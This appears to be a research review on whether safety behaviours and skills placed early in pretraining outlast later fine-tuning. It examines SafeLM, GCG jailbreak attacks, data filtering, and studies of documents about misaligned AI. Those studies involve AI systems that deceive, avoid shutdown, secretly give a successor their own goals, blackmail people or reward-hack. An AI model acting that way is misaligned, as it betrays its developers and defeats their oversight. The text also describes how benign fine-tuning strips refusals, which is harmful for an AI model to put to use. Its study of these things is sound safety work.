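To explain the effect, Feng and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network, the kind that Springer and colleagues used for overtraining. The product of the network's two weight matrices determines its output, and this product breaks down into separate features, each with a strength. Shared features need the same strength in every task, while conflicting features need strengths that differ between tasks. Specialized features matter only for the target, and neither the web text nor the later data activates them.

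The argument has three steps:

1. The network learns strong features first, and never learns a feature that its data do not activate. If a specialized feature has strength β in the target data, and the target makes up a fraction α of pretraining, its strength in the mixture is α × β. A small α is enough if β is large.
2. Post-training can adjust a feature that is already there but can't create one. The gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so a feature that is zero in both layers gets no gradient.
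3. The later data never activate the specialized feature, so they produce no gradient for it and leave it as it was.

Here is an example with one feature of each kind. The numbers are strengths.

| Feature | Web text | 97% web text, 3% music | Music | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Conflicting | 0.1 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose pretraining ends when the network has learned its two strongest features. On web text alone, these are the shared feature and the conflicting feature. With 3 percent music, the specialized feature is stronger than the conflicting one (0.15 versus 0.127), so the network learns the specialized feature instead. Any share of music above about 2.4 percent would have the same effect.

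The loss is the sum of the squared errors in strength. After post-training on music, the network without early music has the conflicting feature right, at 1, but its specialized feature is stuck at 0 instead of 5, so its loss is 25. The network with early music has the specialized feature right, but its conflicting feature is stuck at 0, so its loss is 1. Training on chemistry then pulls the first network's conflicting feature back to 0.1, which adds 0.9², or 0.81, to its loss on music. It doesn't change the second network, whose loss stays at 1.

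| Pretraining | Music loss before chemistry | Music loss after chemistry | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 25 | 25.81 | 0.81 |
| 3% music | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The specialized feature survives because the later loss has no curvature in that direction, which is also why the trace in the previous section's two-weight network is permanent.

The theory only partly matches the experiments. In the example, early exposure makes the immediate loss much lower, whereas the language models trained to convergence had nearly equal immediate losses. The example would show a gap with other numbers too, because the specialized feature can overtake the conflicting one in the mixture only if it is the stronger of the two in the music data, so a network without it always does worse on music.

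Two of the formal conditions also contradict each other. One requires the specialized feature to be less than half as strong as the change in the conflicting feature between web text and music. The other requires the specialized feature to overtake the conflicting feature in the mixture, which it can do only if it is stronger than that whole change. The example keeps only the second condition.

The protection also depends on when pretraining stops. If it continued until the network with early music had learned all three features, post-training would bring its music loss to 0 and chemistry would then raise it to 0.81. The network would forget as much as one without early music, although its final loss would still be far lower. In this model, then, a protected feature reduces forgetting only if the network also does not rely on the conflicting one. Feng describes the theory in the thesis as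 an illustration of a mechanism, not a proof about language models, which seems right.

### Repeating the target during pretraining

Feng and colleagues included the target data in pretraining at most once. Specialized pretraining goes further by repeating a small dataset throughout pretraining, then fine-tuning on it as usual. Researchers tried this with a billion-parameter model, 200 billion tokens of pretraining and three datasets of about 300 million tokens each. When a dataset made up 5 percent of the mixture, the model went through it about 33 times before fine-tuning. The table compares the results with ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same data.

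| Target | Reduction in target loss | Factor by which it cut the pretraining needed | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 | 23% |

Repeating data did less harm when it was mixed with web text. In fine-tuning, where the models trained only on the target data, the loss on held-out target text began to rise after about five passes. Models that had already trained on the music data 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than models training on it for the first time. They also lost less of their general ability, partly because they had less left to learn.

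Starting earlier was not always better. With only 30 million tokens of music, repeating them from the beginning led to overfitting in long runs, and adding them during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. These experiments ended with fine-tuning on the target, so they don't show how long the target skill would last. They also gave the specialized models more total exposure to the target.

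### Mixing old data into fine-tuning

If mixing is what helps, it might also help late in training. Kotha and Liang (2026) tested this in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, using a 150-million-parameter model trained on 4 billion tokens in all. The target data were 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, which the model could repeat. Developers normally replay pre-training data to protect old skills, but here it improved the new skill.

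They express the gains as data efficiency. A gain of 2 means the comparison method would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss. The first column of results below compares replay with ordinary fine-tuning. The other two columns use a stronger baseline, in which the target data comes at the end of a single continuous training run.

| Target | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay at the end of a single run | Best schedule, with the option of earlier target data |
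|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Moving some of the target data earlier helped with mathematics and instructions but gave no additional benefit for code. Once three quarters of the target data were in the earlier stage, replay stopped helping and sometimes hurt performance. Moving data earlier and using replay may therefore solve some of the same problem. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few updates of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small sample.

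The learning rate schedule had a larger effect than either. For mathematics, lowering the rate only over the last 10 percent of training, rather than throughout, had the same effect as using 28 times as much data. Comparisons of early and late data can therefore be misleading if the late data get a poor schedule.

Replay also helped when the researchers fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. It raised success at navigating websites by up to 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. But they always measured performance on the target task right after training on it, as in the specialized pretraining experiments. A better immediate loss doesn't imply better retention, since the two moved in opposite directions in the fixed-budget experiment.

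Feng and colleagues did add a later stage. When they replayed web text by mixing 1 percent of it into post-training, the 135-million-parameter model retained the target better, whether or not it had seen the target early. At a billion parameters, replay alone had little effect on target retention, even at 10 percent, but dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, did help. Combining early exposure, replay and dropout gave the best frontier. Dropout changes neither the data nor their order, so timing is only one of several ways to make a skill more durable.

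### Reasoning data in pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, worked at a much larger scale, pretraining 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For some of the models, a fifth of those tokens were questions with worked answers, mostly in mathematics and code. All the models then underwent SFT on reasoning data, and two then underwent RL.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | SFT | Average score after SFT | Average score after RL |
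|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 26.6 | 37.9 |
| None | Twice the data | 34.0 | Not tested |
| Small, high-quality set | Standard | 37.3 | Not tested |
| Large, varied set plus the small one | Standard | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The model without early reasoning data did not catch up when it got twice as much SFT data. Akter and colleagues conclude that reasoning data in pretraining builds a lasting foundation that SFT can't replace.

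The results don't isolate timing, however. The early reasoning data came to 200 billion tokens, and the model without it never received anything like that amount later. Doubling the SFT data closed only a small part of that gap, but it brought the model within 3.3 points of the one pretrained on the small dataset, and slightly ahead of it in science, 40.7 to 40.0. We would expect much the same results if data volume explained the difference.

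The advantage lasted through SFT and RL, but those stages also trained reasoning, which makes this an easier test of durability than later training on chemistry. Akter and colleagues report that the advantage grew with each stage, but the set of benchmarks changed and came to include harder problems, so the gaps are not directly comparable.

### Early, spread out or mixed?

When Feng and colleagues move music into pretraining, they change three things at once: the model sees the music earlier, sees it over a longer period, and learns it alongside web text, so each update has to suit both. A block of pure music at the very start would make the exposure earlier without spreading it out or mixing it with web text. Short blocks of pure music at intervals would spread it out without mixing, although with small updates, alternating two kinds of data has almost the same effect as mixing them.

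The evidence that moving data earlier is enough to make its effects last is weak. Besides Chang and colleagues' result, Wei and colleagues found that the model had no measurable memory at the end of training of passages inserted only in the first quarter. The clearest case of lasting benefits from an early, unmixed block of data is Shinnick and colleagues' stack training, but they measured how well it prepared the model for other tasks, not whether the model kept the stack skill.

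Models memorize details better when the details come late in training. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) inserted secret codes eight times each into fine-tuning data and measured how strongly the model favored the right code over alternatives. At a constant learning rate, the median score was 3.68 when the codes came early in fine-tuning, 8.74 in the middle and 13.29 near the end, with the same relative spacing between appearances. The paper measured these scores immediately, with no later stage of training, and they agree with the immediate losses in the fixed-budget experiment.

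The spacing of the codes also had some effect of its own, since it changed how well they were memorized even when the last appearance fell in the same part of training. Spacing may matter more for skills that are slow to learn. Chang and colleagues inferred that a model's knowledge of a fact builds up only if the fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance has faded, which favors regular exposure over a single early block.

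Harwani and Zheng propose regularly exposing the model to data that it will mainly see later. At each training step, with a small probability, they replace the ordinary batch with a batch of that data. They do this throughout training because no one knows exactly when the sensitive early period ends. Large models need little or no such exposure. The method needs no new data, but the model sees some of the later data more often, so the method does not separate the effects of spacing and repetition.

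Mixing has the best support of the three explanations. Replay during post-training made the target more durable in the smaller model, even though it is neither early nor widely spread. Repeated data also did less damage when general text surrounded it. The main evidence against this explanation is that replay showed no clear benefit at a billion parameters. This may mean that mixing has to happen while the network is still forming its features, as the linear theory suggests. If so, early placement and mixing would work only in combination.

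When tasks conflict, mixing them evenly throughout training can make a model less likely to learn both. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some models saw both tasks equally often throughout. Others started with 90 percent of their training examples from one task and moved gradually to an even split. All 100 models with the uneven start learned both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on an even mixture.

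The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task. Models trained on the even mixture began refusing the other task too, while those with the uneven start mostly did not, because they used largely separate parts of the network for the two tasks. Disabling the second attention layer cut accuracy on both tasks to about half in the evenly trained models. In the unevenly trained models, it cut accuracy on one task to 2 percent and left the other at 99 percent. The two schedules also differed in how much data they gave each task, since the dominant task made up about 70 percent of the uneven schedule overall.

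A second experiment came closer to keeping the amounts equal. The models pretrained on a mix of sentences that followed a set of rules and sentences that broke them, then trained only on the rule-following kind. In one group, the share of rule-breaking sentences stayed at 40 percent throughout pretraining, and in the other it rose from 5 to 80 percent. After the final training, both groups wrote sentences that almost always followed the rules. But when a prompt targeted a specific rule, the models that had started with mostly rule-following sentences gave less probability to breaking it.

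These networks are tiny, and the tasks conflict more directly than music and web text do. The findings also conflict less with those of Feng and colleagues than they seem to, because pretraining on a mixture with 3 percent music and then post-training on music alone is also a very uneven schedule. Both sets of results fit the idea that a skill lasts longer, or is easier to change without side effects, when the network has learned it in parts dedicated to that skill.

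## Do safety behaviors built into pretraining outlast those added afterward?

Feng and colleagues moved skills such as writing about music into pretraining. Several groups have done the same with safety training, hoping that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after it is fine-tuned on something else. Their models do keep refusing more reliably than models given ordinary post-training. It is less clear whether the timing or the amount of safety data is responsible, because the data usually came earlier and there was much more of it.

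### Human preferences in pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with models of 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. An automatic scorer rated every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers compared five ways of using the ratings. Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence and then trains on all of the text as usual. The finished model starts writing from the "good" marker, so it produces little toxic text even though it has learned what such text looks like. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

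They also tested introducing the ratings later, taking ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of pretraining and using the ratings only for the rest. Using the ratings throughout always gave better scores. In a second task, which was to avoid revealing personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with ratings throughout, 0.0018 with ratings in the last half and 0.0023 with ratings in the last tenth.

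A model that gets ratings throughout training also gets two or ten times as many as one that gets them only later, so the data-volume account explains this result as well as the primacy account does. Korbak and colleagues themselves link alignment to the quantity of feedback. They measured toxicity right after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would stay low after further training.

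### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did add a later stage. They built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, by scoring web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and changing the harmful ones. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the historical context. It turned those that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker politely refuses a harmful request, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong, which the researchers call moral education.

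The last change was to scatter a special tag through harmful passages. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this tag to filter the model's output. It keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes, and at each step it drops the half that are most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to the tag.

For comparison, they pretrained a model on the raw web text. Both models then had the same instruction tuning, which included standard safety data, and finally a round of benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. Before instruction tuning, it was 44 percent for the raw-text model and 11 percent for the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning brought both close to zero. After the mathematics, the rates were far apart again:

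| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

As with the latent benefit that Feng and colleagues found, a test before the final stage would have missed most of the difference.

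The table compares safety tuning alone with safety tuning on top of safety pretraining. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the raw-text model never saw the rewritten documents, about 100 billion tokens, at any stage. Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction tuning, and the rate after the mathematics training was about 30 percent. But that model saw far fewer tagged examples, so the amount of data could again explain the result.

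### A retest, and safety that arrives late

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, repeated the test with the released SafeLM and with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size and design. They also tried to pass SafeLM's durability on to SmolLM2 through distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In the on-policy version, the student continues prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position. In the off-policy version, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. All the models trained on the same safety tuning data.

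| Model | Attack success before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from a safety-tuned SmolLM2 | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

The first two rows agree with the original result in direction, though all the rates are much lower. But SafeLM and SmolLM2 are not a matched pair. I doubt Shang and colleagues' view that safety pretraining weakened SafeLM's general ability, because the raw-text model that Maini and colleagues trained scored 27.4 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and SafeLM scored 26.6 in the retest. SmolLM2 scored 49.6, most likely because it had far more general pretraining. In the TinyLlama experiments by Ji and colleagues, longer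 pretraining made a fine-tuned behavior fade faster at first, so it may also explain some of SmolLM2's larger loss.

The third row is the most informative for the primacy account. This student had ordinary pretraining and learned SafeLM's behavior afterward, yet its attack success rate rose by only 5 points, compared with 11.6 for ordinary safety tuning. A safety behavior can therefore become fairly durable without being present from the start. The off-policy student had the same teacher and was about as safe before the mathematics training, but afterward it was slightly less safe than the model with ordinary safety tuning, so how the student learned mattered a great deal even when the timing was the same.

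The late version was weaker against training meant to remove its safety behavior. When harmful question-and-answer pairs replaced 20 percent or more of the mathematics data, the on-policy student did no better than the model with ordinary safety tuning. SafeLM remained much safer, with an attack success rate of 23.2 percent at that level.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with a different method. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words, and used the same format in post-training. Models that had the verdicts in both phases and models that had them only in post-training both withstood benign fine-tuning, but the two groups differed when the fine-tuning data were harmful.

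### When should the safety data start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the SafeLM data (rewritten documents, refusals and moral education, with or without tags) after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the run. Until then, the models trained only on safe documents. A fourth model trained only on safe documents throughout. Because the delay never exposed a model to raw harmful text, this is a milder test than adding safety interventions to a model already trained on unfiltered web text.

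The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. Standard decoding picks each token at random from the ten most probable ones. They also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The table gives the starting point that worked best.

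| Test | Standard decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | about 20% (accounts differ) | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper reports its attack success rates in plots, which it describes inconsistently. For standard decoding after the mathematics training, the test that bears most on durability, the best start is 0 or 20 percent according to the caption, about 20 percent according to the main text, and 20 or 60 percent according to the overall summary, so only 20 percent appears in all three. The introduction also describes a delayed start as generally better against GCG, but the detailed results show this advantage only with SafeBeam. The error bands cover repeated sampling from each model, not variation between pretraining runs. With only four starting points,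 a difference between starting at 0 and at 20 percent could easily be noise.

An earlier start also means more safety data. Starting at 0, 20 or 60 percent leaves 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens of training on the new mixture, so the earliest model gets two and a half times as much as the latest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer.

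I find that only half convincing. With standard decoding, the primacy and data-volume accounts both predict that starting at 0 percent is best, and it usually wasn't, which counts against the simple form of both. But the amount of safety data could have its own optimum, for example if too much synthetic text early on interferes with learning ordinary language. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter could use the same 240 billion tokens of the mixture in the first 40 percent of one run and the last 40 percent of another.

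It is easier to explain why SafeBeam works better with an early start. It depends on the model predicting the tag accurately, and a model that sees the tag from the beginning gets the most training at predicting it. Linear probes support this explanation, since they separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that started earlier, especially when the data included tags. However, an earlier start also means more training on the tag, so the benefit may come partly from quantity rather than timing.

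Later work sometimes cites this study in support of starting early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), for example, lists it among the evidence that information from early in training can have persistent effects on behavior. The probes and most of the SafeBeam results are consistent with that claim, but the results with standard decoding, which is how people usually run a model, mostly favor starting later. The study provides stronger evidence that including some safety data in pretraining is better than using safe documents alone, since the model trained only on safe documents was the least safe of the four after pretraining.

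### The same safety text, early or late

In a cleaner test of timing, Minder and colleagues pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. A language model had written short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents, judging their content against a list of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the training mix.

One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining, where the original documents appeared again as context but did not count toward the loss. Both models therefore learned from the same tokens, and both had the same SFT.

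The model with early comments followed the principles more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. On these dilemmas, it beat the midtraining model by about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair of models (1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens) and 19 points in the larger pair. The midtraining model did as well or better on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

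This is stronger evidence that timing matters than either Korbak and colleagues or Sam and colleagues provide, but the learning rate still differs between the early and late comments. Midtraining here means the final stage of pretraining, when the learning rate is falling, so the late comments produced smaller updates. The early comments were also spread over the whole run. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

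When the researchers continued training, the models with early comments kept their lead on values, but resistance to jailbreaks fell in all the models. Replaying 5 percent safety data restored that resistance. Placing the comments early thus seems to have helped with values more than with refusals, the behavior most of the other studies measure.

### Knowledge the model never had

Developers can also use pretraining for safety by removing dangerous text from the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text on areas of biology that could help someone cause harm. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models' knowledge with questions on related but less dangerous material. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered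 model on these questions and about as well on general tests.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific text from the filtered areas. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

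Shang and colleagues saw the same contrast after fine-tuning on mathematics. The filtered model's score on the biology questions rose from 24.6 to 25.2 percent. A different model, which had learned the material and was then trained to suppress it, rose from 28.1 to 36.3 percent.

The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect that collecting good data on the missing subject would be harder than running more steps.

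That difficulty is the main difference between never having learned something and having learned to refuse. Suppose a model goes along with a harmful request with probability c, and gives a correct answer with probability k when it does. Then

chance of a correct harmful answer = c × k

Refusal training lowers c, the chance that the model complies with a harmful request, but doesn't change k, the chance that it can answer correctly if it complies. If c is 0.02 and k is 0.9, the chance of a harmful answer is 1.8 percent. If fine-tuning on mathematics raises c to 0.4, that chance becomes 36 percent. The fine-tuning data doesn't need to contain anything harmful, because the weights already contain the answer. Filtering the pretraining data lowers k, and fine-tuning on mathematics won't supply the missing facts.

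The amount of information involved is also very different. Whether to comply is close to a single yes-or-no choice that applies to many requests at once, so a few examples can reverse it. Restoring 1,000 facts, each with four equally likely answers, takes 2,000 bits, and all of them have to come from the later data. (Why refusals added late are so easy to reverse is a subject for a later section.)

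*Deep Ignorance* is therefore weak evidence that behaviors learned in pretraining last. The filtered model lacks certain knowledge until someone teaches it, so it has no learned behavior for later training to overwrite. The result would probably be much the same if pretraining were a smaller share of total compute, as long as no later phase contained the missing material.

Filtering is far less effective at shaping tendencies, such as refusing, than at removing knowledge. Maini and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on mathematics, a model pretrained only on the safest documents complied with harmful requests more often than one pretrained on raw text. O'Brien and colleagues tested a filtered model from that project and found it only slightly harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and easier to mislead with a series of examples in the prompt. They suggest that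 filtering can block precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not a general style of response, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

Filtering harmful documents out of the training data doesn't always keep a model from learning the knowledge in them. Li and colleagues trained small models on descriptions of an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it, but kept the texts that started from a drug and listed its effects. After benign fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2 percent of the requests for a harmful drug, because it could work backward from the remaining texts. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought that rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73 to 54 percent.

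O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on the biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination they tried withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage at once.

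## Do stories about AI read in pretraining still shape the model after post-training?

The refusals and moral comments in the previous section show a model how to respond, but text that only describes AI systems might also shape its behavior. The web has a lot of this text, from science fiction to safety research, and much of it depicts machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model may learn from it how an AI usually acts, then act that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people want from the system. They also tested whether documents about well-behaved AIs make a model behave better.

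### Four models with the same post-training

They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

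The test has 4,174 questions, each with a dilemma and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own. The misaligned action always has a practical advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents for each. They were written as news articles, research papers or film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

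All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table gives the share of the 2,671 questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers tested the post-trained models with several system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question), and the table shows results for two of them.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, with "AI assistant" prompt | After, with "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
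|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary text and misaligned AIs | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary text and aligned AIs | 9% | 12% | 9% |

With the last prompt, the documents about aligned AIs still made a 25-point difference. The gap was about as large on the textbook questions (31 versus 7 percent), so the models had not simply memorized answers.

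The prompt in the middle column is close to the one used before post-training, so those two columns are the fairest comparison. Three of the four models moved by less than 4 points between those two columns. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in the post-training data mostly dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the questions are about deception and power-seeking. The effect of the documents therefore survived a phase that hardly trained the behavior in question, which is a much easier test than surviving training on the same kind of dilemma.

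The model trained on misaligned documents is the exception. It started as the most misaligned of the four and ended less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, the opposite of self-fulfilling misalignment. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target, which fits Maini and colleagues' finding that pretraining only on the safest documents can backfire. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the misalignment rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training and with the same proportion of misaligned documents in the mix. Each model was trained only once, so some of this may be chance.

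### Does it matter when the documents appear?

Tice and colleagues also trained versions whose data included the documents only late in training. One version's data included them only in midtraining. Another's included them only in a final block of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, made up of half synthetic documents and half replay. The post-training rates in this table are for questions without a system prompt.

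| Documents | When | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AIs | Final block only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
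| Misaligned AIs | Final block only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect the later they appeared in training, as the recency account predicts. This held whether they showed good AIs or bad ones. The data-volume account predicts the reverse, because the models given documents throughout were trained on 11 times as many as those given them only late.

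After post-training, the final block of aligned documents came within 2 points of the full treatment, though it made up only about 0.2 percent of the tokens before post-training. Even that gap is doubtful, because the standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points and reflect only differences between prompt wordings, not between training runs. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the two rates were 9.3 and 9.4 percent. In a repeat of the comparison on filtered web text, the final block did better without a system prompt and worse with one. The full treatment therefore had no reliable advantage, despite using eleven times as much data.

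The amount each model changed during post-training gives some support to the primacy account. The misalignment rate rose by 4 points in the model that saw aligned documents throughout training, compared with 14 points in the model that saw them in the final block and 18 in the model that saw them only in midtraining. The early documents may have made the effect more stable. But the first model also saw far more documents, including the same ones in midtraining, so the comparison can't separate order from volume. A model given half a billion tokens of documents at the start and none later would have separated the two, but nobody trained one.

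The results for misaligned documents are harder to reconcile with either account. Compared with midtraining alone, adding 5 billion tokens of early documents lowered the final misalignment rate by 11 points when the documents showed good AIs and by 18 points when they showed bad ones. If models held on to what they learned first, or most often, the early misaligned documents should have raised the rate. Instead, either kind of early text about AI dilemmas seems to have made the models respond better to post-training.

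The two late versions used the same amount of synthetic text and the same peak learning rate, which was three quarters of the pretraining peak. But the synthetic text made up only 1 percent of midtraining, compared with half of the final block. This higher concentration may be why the effects of the final block lasted better, although that block also came later.

As with the comments that Minder and colleagues added to pretraining, aligned documents spread throughout training worked better than those in midtraining alone. Minder and colleagues did not test a short, concentrated block at the end. They found that the benefits shrank when the SFT data did not express the same character as the comments. So the value of early documents depends partly on post-training.

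### What later fine-tuning did to these models

To see whether the effects would last, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. All the models stayed close to their post-training misalignment rates. If elasticity were at work, the rate for the model trained on misaligned documents should have climbed from about 27 percent back toward 51, but it didn't. The correction made by a few billion tokens of post-training was as durable as the effect of the aligned documents.

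An early draft of the study reported the opposite. After about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning, the models given ordinary text and those given misaligned documents seemed to return to their rates from before post-training. The draft presented this as the first evidence of elasticity with realistic alignment data. The longer run did not reproduce the result, and the researchers withdrew the claim, concluding that they had mostly read a pattern into noise. Anyone who cites this project as support for elasticity is probably relying on the draft.

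No choice of pretraining data consistently protected the models against harmful fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

### A larger model with reasoning training

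None of this post-training included RL. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test with the kind of RL that produces reasoning models. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues and another on the same amount of the misaligned documents. The third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

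On the original questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order after RL. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller again on the textbook questions. In five of seven chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second on a test of concern for human well-being. The average scores of all three models did not differ significantly on tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems it can pass only by cheating.

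The results fit better with the documents' effects failing to generalize than with OpenAI's summary that they tend to disappear with reasoning training. The gap between the models closed mainly as the tests became less like the documents. On the questions closest to the documents, the effect lasted through RL. In the agentic tests, there may have been no effect even before RL. To show that RL removed an effect, a test would need to find a difference between the models on the same agentic tasks before RL and none afterward.

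Geodesic Research, the nonprofit that produced the original documents, replied along similar lines. It stressed that the effect had survived heavy RL on questions close to the documents, and that the aligned model did better on some agentic tests that resembled the documents. The second point is weak, because the same model did worst of the three on another agentic test, and chance would produce a few wins and losses anyway. Geodesic also noted that in most settings the misaligned documents helped as much as the aligned ones. It inferred that the main effect was to make ideas about alignment more prominent in the model, not to give it a good or bad character. This matches the odd result in Geodesic's own models, where early misaligned documents lowered the misalignment rate.

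OpenAI cautions that the amount of text may have been too small, and that documents placed earlier in training might have lasted better through RL.

### Teaching a model that it cheats

An earlier Anthropic study did measure the same behavior before and after post-training. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested continued pretraining on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set of documents (150 million tokens) described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The other set (92 million tokens) described Claude as never doing this. Neither set contained demonstrations.

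The documents changed behavior in the direction they described. In the most capable model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent with the first set and fell to 3.5 percent with the second. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens.

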